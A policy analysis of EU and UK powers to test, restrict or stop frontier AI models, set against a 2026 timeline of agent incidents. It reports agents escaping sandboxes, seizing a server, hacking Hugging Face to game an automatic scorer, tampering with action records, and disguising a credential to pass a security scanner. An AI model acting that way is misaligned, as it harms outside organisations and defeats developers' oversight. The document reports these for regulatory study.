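The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states. The office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the developer's answers to its questions were insufficient. If a model has systemic risk, the office can also evaluate it to investigate that risk, particularly after a qualified alert. This second ground doesn't require the office to suspect a breach of the rules or to send questions first, so it could go straight to testing Larch.

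*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, contains the detailed rules on the European Commission's access to models. The Commission may demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Its evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while it is running. They can get any kind of access that the developer's own employees have, if it suits the purpose of the evaluation.

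As written, this exceeds AL3, the deepest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues described. The Commission can also specify how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. Otherwise, a developer could comply while making the service too slow for evaluators to complete enough runs.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record the evaluation, as far as needed to keep the tests sound and confidential. This keeps the developer from training its next model to pass the tests. But logs also help to detect theft and to trace an agent that escapes its test environment, so the Commission would need to keep good records of its own.

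The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared owners, staff and resources, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. These are sensible checks on conflicts of interest, but they may count against many of the best-qualified people, since evaluators have learned to test frontier models largely by working with the companies that make them. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

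For Larch, the process could take too long. Suppose the panel issues its alert on 7 May, the Commission consults the Board the following week, and evaluators get access on Monday 24 May. That would be fast for a body that first has to consult 27 countries. If the evaluators then take the code's 20 working days, they will finish around 18 June, 18 days after the planned release. None of these steps automatically suspends the release, whereas American drug law makes the manufacturer wait until the FDA is satisfied.

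### Restrictions and fines

If the tests confirm the danger, the Commission can request measures under Article 93 of the AI Act and fine a developer that does not comply. It may ask the developer to reduce the risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It may also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model.

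Oddly, Article 93 requires an evaluation before measures to mitigate a systemic risk, but withdrawal, the harsher measure, only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this would let the Commission keep Larch off the market without testing it or showing that its developer broke a rule. The developer would probably point to a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act), reproduced in Springlex (2024), that presents restriction and withdrawal as ways to enforce the developer's obligations. The Commission could reply that the same recital mentions measures for "identified systemic risks" and that mitigating those risks is one of the obligations. No court has had to choose between these readings.

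The dispute might also end in an agreement. The Commission can open a structured dialogue, in which Larch's developer might offer to give the model only to vetted security teams for the first three months. The Commission can then make that commitment legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic made promises to the US government in June to get its models back online, but no comparable statute governed those talks.

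Commentators disagree about what a refusal would cost. Lawfare put the maximum fine for withholding information or refusing access at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single ceiling of 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to a developer that intentionally or negligently

- breaks the relevant rules of the Act
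- fails to answer a request for information properly
- refuses access for an evaluation
- ignores a measure requested under Article 93.

If the fine for refusing access were a third of the fine for breaking the rules, a developer hiding a breach could save money by keeping the evaluators out.

The 3% becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. If Larch's developer had a turnover of €30 billion, it could be fined up to €900 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. A fine of that size could change what a company reports, although the Commission must keep each fine proportionate and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

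Fines are still too slow to stop a release. Before imposing one, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. Larch's developer planned to release the model 28 days after the first alarming result.

### An urgent order needs a suspected breach

Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 allows the Commission to act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission must also find a prima facie infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

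Whether this would help with Larch depends on what its developer has done. If the company skipped tests it had promised to run, or gave the AI Office misleading answers, the Commission could probably act within days. The case is harder if Larch might do serious damage even though the company tested it carefully and followed the code of practice. The danger is urgent, but the developer can plausibly say it has obeyed every rule.

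The Commission's best argument would be that Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, so a developer about to release a model with a serious remaining risk has not complied with the Act. The argument is plausible, and a prima facie finding does not require full proof. It is weaker against a developer that followed the code, because the Act encourages developers to rely on the code. It is also weaker when a danger merely "cannot be ruled out", because it is hard to say how much mitigation is enough for a danger that has not yet been measured.

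The Commission can still take the slower route through Articles 92 and 93, because an evaluation of systemic risk does not require a breach. But it has no order that it can clearly use in the first days, based on danger alone, while it finds out how serious the danger is. Frances Kelsey had something close to this power with thalidomide, because she could hold the drug back without showing that the company had done anything wrong.

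A developer might challenge the legality of the emergency power. The power appears in a regulation that the Commission adopted under Articles 92 and 101, which authorise it to settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines. The developer could argue that an order to block a product goes beyond such details. The Commission would presumably answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. The first company to receive such an order would have a strong commercial reason to challenge it in court.

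### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

The example so far has assumed that the Commission could use its powers on Larch in May, before anyone outside the company had the model. Whether it could is the most disputed question about the Act's reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their developers place them on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets this to mean that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. If so, the Commission could not use its powers on Larch until 31 May.

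There are good arguments for a wider reading. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that arise from a model's development, and Article 52 requires them to give notice once they know that a model will meet the threshold, which can be long before release. A company's internal use of its own model is normally exempt if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect anyone's rights. According to the Commission's 2024 guidance, which relies on Recital 97, this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

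The narrow reading is still plausible, because in EU law a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. The duties in Articles 52 and 55 apply to general-purpose models, so if the definition excludes an unreleased model, the duties do not apply to it. But the exclusion covers only research, development and prototyping, and much internal use falls outside those categories. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as covered when a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service that it provides to others. That could include Larch if the company's programmers use it every day to write code for its public chatbot. The Commission's case therefore looks stronger for a model the company already uses in its work than for one it is still testing.

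The Commission interprets its powers more narrowly than the widest reading of the Act would allow. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official said the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, and gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

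This reading would not help the Commission act early, because a compulsory power would become available only after the model had escaped. It also has little basis in the text of the Act, which refers to placing a model on the market and does not mention escapes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a more promising argument from people familiar with the matter, who said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a court agreed, the Commission could ask about a developer's containment before anything had escaped.

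Developers also have practical reasons not to rely on the narrow reading. A frontier developer usually has other models on the European market, and the Commission can ask how it tests and contains those. If Larch's developer refuses to discuss the model in May, it may face a request for access on the day of release, when customers are waiting.

### Three rounds of questions

For a year before August 2026, the Commission dealt with developers informally, and they gave the AI Office information and took part in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission's FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and says that the Commission may use formal powers if the dialogues prove insufficient. On 31 July, two days before the powers began, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about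 the summer's hacking incidents before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks.

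Under Article 91, developers of general-purpose models must answer these letters, although the title, "Simple request for information", could suggest that a reply is optional. Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a simple request about some AI systems, as distinct from the models underneath them, but risks a fine if its reply is misleading.

October's news coverage was about the incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen listed the same topics that month as in August, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, so it is unclear whether the October reports describe new requests or the earlier ones. Bloomberg reports that the Commission contacted both companies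 in October, while Virkkunen, speaking to Portuguese journalists in November, mentioned only the August requests and a later round.

The Commission sent that later round to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question is the clearest example so far of the Commission using its formal powers to ask about an emerging risk.

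Virkkunen admitted that the Commission did not have the full picture. Companies had filed incident reports, but she said in Lisbon that they sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. Companies cannot report what they do not know, which is one reason for officials to test models and inspect containment themselves.

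There is no public sign that they have used Article 92 to do so. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The models ENISA tested came through negotiation and offers.

| Power | What the Commission needs first | Publicly known use against OpenAI or Anthropic by 4 December 2026 |
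|---|---|---|
| Demand information | A need to check compliance, or a justified request from the scientific panel | August requests on safety, then questions about incidents |
| Test a model | Insufficient information about compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | None |
| Require mitigation of a systemic risk | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall | The measure must be necessary and appropriate; it is unsettled whether there must also be a breach | None |
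| Issue an urgent interim order | Urgency and a prima facie infringement | None |
| Impose a fine | An intentional or negligent breach or refusal, and a hearing | None; proceedings reportedly planned |

Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine. The Commission can test a model without opening them, so their absence does not explain why no evaluation has begun. The dispute over unreleased models may be part of the reason, since the agents that caused the trouble were running in tests. But both companies sell models in Europe, and the Commission could evaluate the released versions.

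### Enough people to use the powers?

Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). They have to read the replies to the August requests, follow up the incidents, continue the informal talks and prepare for evaluations. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare, which also warns that there are few independent evaluators qualified to help.

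A small staff can send a demanding letter, but a serious evaluation needs tests that may take months to build. The February notice under Article 52 is therefore valuable, provided someone has time to act on it.

In November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA published an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, joined them. According to Uuk, whose newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, they want the Commission to go beyond asking questions and use its other powers where needed, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what developers report about their computing and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

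The Commission has reasons to move gradually. Formal probes could worsen relations with Washington, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. If the Commission rushed an order and the Court of Justice cancelled it, later orders would be weaker. The Commission's record on large online platforms suggests that it can open cases quickly but still take a long time to finish them. It opened proceedings against X and others within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, but Lawfare notes that none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year.

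These reasons for caution apply more to fines and withdrawals than to testing. An evaluation does not take a model off the market, and Article 92 allows the Commission to conduct one without accusing the company of anything. It would also give the Commission evidence that does not depend on the developers' answers.

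## June to October 2026: whether earlier powers would have caught the summer's incidents

The incidents behind the Commission's questions happened mostly during developers' own training and tests, often with models the public could not use. Their dates show when a developer first saw a sign of trouble, understood it, and told a government. The case for acting early can be tested by asking what an official with more power could have done between those dates.

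### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the attack on Hugging Face back to ordinary training tasks in May. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get out through a server that supplied software to many agents at once. Four days later another agent left a note on that server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

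By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. At about the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as cases of unauthorized internet access. Staff saw what was at least a near miss more than six weeks before the attack.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the test. The server failed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant. Early on 8 July agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of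 Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code collections.

Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, and went public the following day.

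It is less clear when governments heard about the attack. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI approached it about the attack, but the article draws on a Reuters report that OpenAI called partly inaccurate. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives no date for this. European officials say they heard before the public did. If so, OpenAI told them on 20 or 21 July, because it did not know earlier.

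OpenAI had seen similar behaviour from a model its staff used internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. A user told it to post results only to an internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on a public website. In another task it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI paused internal use after several such incidents, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. Access had been back for several weeks by 20 July, so the pause very probably came before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not say in the post whether this model took part in the attack, or whether it had told a government about the pause.

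The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's text, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents already had a way to fake answers to the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting the fakes.

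*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) covers 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI defined. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of the weeks in which someone could have prevented the attack. In that fairly candid account, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Anthropic's breaches, the Medicare portal and an official test

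Anthropic found its own incidents by searching old test records. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the company began the search on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and suspended all its hacking evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems while mistakenly assuming it was still in a simulation. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

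The law firm Lowenstein Sandler adds that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected ones. An inspector who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six:

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.04.

The inspector would have had to read about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding an incident, so spot checks are a poor way to find this kind of event. But Anthropic found all three incidents within about a day of starting to look, so an order to search every record would have been easy to obey.

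Australia's government waited longest to be told of an incident. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the access. The company waited between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. A reporting deadline would not have kept the agent out, but it would have let the portal's owners look for damage and fix the weakness sooner.

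AISI deliberately gave agents live internet access in its own hacking test, and 10 of the 122 runs led to unauthorised actions. That rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's six in 141,006, because Anthropic's tests were meant to be simulations and most runs never reached the internet.

| Incident | First sign | When the tester understood it | When a government heard | What a regulator could have done earlier |
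|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Failures during internal use | Before the pause; no date given | Not stated | Limit what the model could reach |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | About 26 May | 20 July | EU: by 21 July; US: date unclear | Demand the records; stop the tests in June or block the restart on 7 July |
| Anthropic's three breaches, from April | None recognised before the review | 23–24 July | EU: before 30 July | Check the test networks; order a search of old records |
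| Medicare portal, 18 June | Known to OpenAI in August | August | 10 September | Order a search of old records; set a deadline for telling victims |
| AISI's test | Found by AISI itself | On discovery | AISI is part of the government | Require approval for live internet access |

### What the developers stopped on their own

The companies acted quickly once they understood what had happened. OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests on 20 July, the day it made the connection, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that led the attack.

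In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gives the Hugging Face attack and the preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level as its reasons for the two-week training pause and the longer hold on its largest planned run that followed in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of Astra workloads also remained paused until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it let only a small group of testers use the model's advanced hacking abilities.

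According to California's complaint against OpenAI, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, there was another escape on 20 September, when an agent got out of its environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. In its August report, OpenAI had said it aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and expected them to pause the work if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30. The allegation has not been tested in court, but if it is right, OpenAI missed its own target less than a month after publishing it.

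By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause, covering training, testing and other use of its most capable models with software tools. The Press Trust of India linked the decision to the escape on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a developer holding back a model because of its behaviour rather than its abilities. By December AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

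In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said that it too had stopped some work, halting external hacking evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions a temporary halt in training.

These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop faster than any regulator could force it to. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym within hours, whereas the EU must give a company at least 21 days to respond before fining it. Opponents of new powers can also fairly point out that OpenAI delayed profitable products without being ordered to. But all the known pauses came after the attack on Hugging Face, apart from the undated pause in the long-running model's internal use. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume, and nobody outside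 could make them wait longer.

On 4 September the state legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws called on developers to negotiate a voluntary pacing agreement with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They did not want the agreement to replace legislation.

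### If OpenAI had been obliged to report near misses

California's law was in force throughout, but it probably did not require a report. The attack could qualify only under the clause on models that deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought the hardest condition to meet was that the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They wrote in July, before investigators reported that agents had tried to tamper with records of their own actions. That finding makes deception easier to show, although OpenAI says the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, with little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. The finding does not make the condition about catastrophic risk easier to meet.

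Suppose instead that the law had required a report whenever an agent reached a network its developer had closed to it or took control of the developer's systems. The table shows when reports would have been due under three possible deadlines.

| What OpenAI staff learned | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: agents had internet access they were not allowed | 27 May | 29 May | 10 June |
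| 27 June: an alert led to the hacking test | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: agents had taken control of a server | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |

With a 15-day deadline, the report on the June alert would have arrived on the second day of the attack, and the report on the server a week after the attack ended. The server report would have reached officials before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July only under the 24-hour deadline. The May report would have arrived in time under any of the deadlines, even for the access to the Medicare portal on 18 June.

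Officials might not have understood the May report. OpenAI had the full records and engineers who knew the system, and it still missed the significance. A short notice that an agent had reached the internet would also have been one of many. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. An official would have been more likely to react to the third report in six weeks from one company, especially if it described a captured server. Even then, the official would have needed either the power to stop the tests or a company willing to stop them when asked.

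The evidence is stronger that a report could have helped other developers. Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had gone public, and found its first breach three months after it happened. If a regulator had circulated OpenAI's May finding in early June, Anthropic might have searched then, discovered the April breach and closed its test networks before any later breach. But a quiet notice about a near miss would have been less alarming than a public attack, and Anthropic might have ignored it unless the regulator had also ordered a search.

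A reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for risks, so Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, and regular reports on unreleased models instead of reports tied to a launch. They also want investigative powers for regulators, because officials often won't know which details they need until after a serious event. The California case supports this. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says that OpenAI failed to answer detailed questions about the 80 incidents, although the state had served a subpoena at the end of September.

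### If officials had tested the models before release

A right to test models before release would not have covered the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. A review at release can also miss incidents that happen during testing. On 26 June, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the US government, agents in one of its hacking tests took administrator control of the company's server.

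A power to test internal models as well would have covered the model involved, but the tests might not have revealed this danger. In its report, OpenAI blames an unusual combination of circumstances. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also had far more time to reason than OpenAI's customers get, and they shared a server where they could leave messages. If an outside evaluator had run a few copies of the model in a separate, well-sealed environment, the copies would not have had that server, and the problem might not have appeared.

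OpenAI's long-running model showed its worst behaviour only when staff gave it real work, not in the company's standard tests. Officials who wanted to find these dangers early would again have needed the incident logs and a view of the developer's network more than a copy of the model.

A power over model releases is better suited to the cases of Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, where OpenAI had a worrying result and a launch date. OpenAI voluntarily restricted or shelved the model in both cases, so the power would have mattered only if officials had wanted a longer delay or stricter conditions than the company did.

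### If someone outside had controlled the tests

A rule about the tests would probably have had the best chance of preventing the attack. OpenAI had two obvious points at which to stop, the alert on 27 June and the restart on 7 July, but its staff decided to continue both times. A rule modelled on prompt corrective action for banks would have taken that choice away. For example, it could have required OpenAI to stop every hacking test once agents had taken control of part of its network, and to get an inspector's approval before restarting.

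The inspector might still have approved the restart, because OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about and the agents got out through one that nobody had found. A requirement for several independent barriers would have been more reliable than an inspection, because it does not depend on finding every flaw in advance. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule, which bars its riskiest work from any direct or indirect route to the open internet and puts two separate layers of network isolation around it. OpenAI also says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI tuned the monitoring with knowledge of the attack, and an alert helps only if someone then stops the run, which nobody did on 27 June.

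Anthropic's breaches look easier to prevent. Its tests were supposed to be closed off from the internet but were not, and a mandatory check before each series of runs would have had a good chance of catching the mistake. Stopping all of OpenAI's agent work in late May would have prevented the agent's access to the Medicare portal, but repairing the shared server would have prevented it only if the agent had used that server to get online.

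Tighter control has a drawback, because developers learn how dangerous a model is by running these tests. If a regulator had shut down OpenAI's hacking evaluations for the whole summer, it might also have delayed the discovery on 6 August that Astra could be Critical. OpenAI faced the same problem during its own pause and moved safety work to the secured systems first. A regulator could similarly let a test resume as soon as its environment met the standard, without waiting for the rest of the company.

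Any such rule would also have to cover government testers, because a law that applied only to companies would not have changed AISI's test.

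## September to December 2026: proposals for a legal power to stop

No British official in 2026 had the legal power to make a developer stop a dangerous test or hold back a model. AISI, Britain's testing institute, sees only what companies agree to show it. Between September and November, two parliamentary committees recommended a law to change this. Campaigners, American legislators and AI companies also made proposals. The proposals differ mainly in when officials may step in and who has to prove what.

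### The bill that did not appear

The British government had already promised legislation once. In January 2025 it agreed with an earlier Commons committee that AI needed its own law, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and give AISI a basis in statute. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, citing media reports, describes the planned bill as modest. The bill would have made the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

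Ministers then stopped talking about new powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark said that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Her successor, Kanishka Narayan, gave much the same answer in April 2026 when asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive abilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a House of Lords debate in June, one speaker called the policy "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

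Regulating at the point of use is sensible for many kinds of AI. For example, whether a loan-scoring program does harm depends on how a bank uses it, and a financial regulator already supervises the bank. But when a developer's agents escape from a hacking test, nobody has started using the product, so regulators of its use have no reason to be involved.

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In February 2026, three of them, covering communications, data protection and equality, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they could neither approve nor refuse a new AI product in advance. They asked for money and better coordination instead of a single new regulator. The equality commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair described as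 equivalent to a 35% cut. The regulators' preference is reasonable for discrimination, which the Equality Act already covers, but it has little bearing on a model that can break into computer networks. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, pointed out that no developed country would do without a dedicated regulator for medicines.

### Two committees ask for a regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group from both houses of Parliament, reported on 14 September. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that British law places most responsibility on those who use AI systems and little on those who design them. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block its release if the risk is unacceptable.

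The committee recommended a single independent regulator with power to set codes of practice and impose sanctions. Every company in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, with heavier duties where the risk is greater, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Some uses of AI would be illegal. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* says the proposed bans would also cover developing some very powerful systems, with the details to follow a public consultation. But the inquiry was mainly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, so the report gives less guidance on how an official should decide whether to stop a frontier model.

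The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined that question directly in an inquiry that opened on 13 October. It first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials followed, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, came out on 18 November.

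The report praises what AISI has achieved through cooperation. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". That last gap is the best reason for a power to stop, because if AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release and its developer disagrees, the developer decides.

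The table lists five of the ten gaps the committee identified, with the evidence and recommendations as SCL and the committee's summary describe them.

| Gap | What the committee heard or cited | What it recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, and AISI relies on cooperation | A duty on developers of designated high-risk systems to give evaluators meaningful access |
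| Independent verification | Companies apply different safety thresholds and judge their own compliance | Legal power to require outside checks of safety claims |
| Training and internal use | Agents had broken out of test environments and reached government systems | Safeguards that apply during development; power to pause high-risk training and testing |
| Evidence before release | Former employees described commercial pressure and questioned the industry's safety culture | Compulsory safety assessments that outsiders scrutinise |
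| Power to stop | Nothing obliges a company to act on a public body's assessment | Power to delay or prohibit deployment, and to suspend a service whose risks nobody can control |

A new regulator, separate from AISI, would hold these powers. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decisions. The committee also wanted the public to know who had set each limit, what evidence supported it, and how a company could challenge it. Anthropic had none of this information when the US Commerce Department cut off its models in June.

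ControlAI, a British campaign group, proposes making AISI the regulator. But a developer might show AISI less if AISI could block its product. NASA, which collects pilots' safety reports but does not regulate aviation, is a good precedent for keeping AISI separate from the regulator. A separate regulator could also supervise AISI's own tests, one of which led agents to attack real organisations.

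However, this arrangement would require Britain either to hire a second group of people who can evaluate frontier models, of whom there are few, or to let the regulator rely on AISI's advice. If AISI passes what it learns to the regulator, developers will have almost as much reason to be guarded with AISI as with the regulator.

### The government's position at the end of November

Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave his response to the growing concern on 30 November, before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees. AISI had written to him the day before. It believed, while stressing its great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee and control them. Burnham proposed four principles, which Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, sets out in a transcript of the session:

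- people can control AI at every level, tell when it is going wrong and intervene
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the companies
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report, though the principles are much less specific than the report. The middle two principles correspond to powers to demand information and require access. The first could support a power to restrict, but its wording leaves unclear whether a regulator or the developer would intervene.

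Burnham wants other countries to agree to these principles in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November 2027, a year after the committee's report. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. None of this gives British officials new powers over developers. The business committee had asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session and warned that work on an international agreement must not delay domestic safeguards.

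Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government had also recently rejected a "kill switch", a power to have an AI model switched off in an emergency. It argues that such a switch works only if countries agree when and how to use it. That is true of a model running on servers around the world, but the committee's proposal to suspend a service in Britain needs no other country's consent. The difficulty of a global switch is therefore a poor reason to reject a power to suspend services nationally.

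On the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, the Associated Press reported. The company decided for itself whether to delay and for how long.

### Four ways to design the power

A law can give officials a power to stop in at least four ways. The table compares the simplest form of each, and a real law could combine several.

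| Design | What triggers it | Who has to prove what | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
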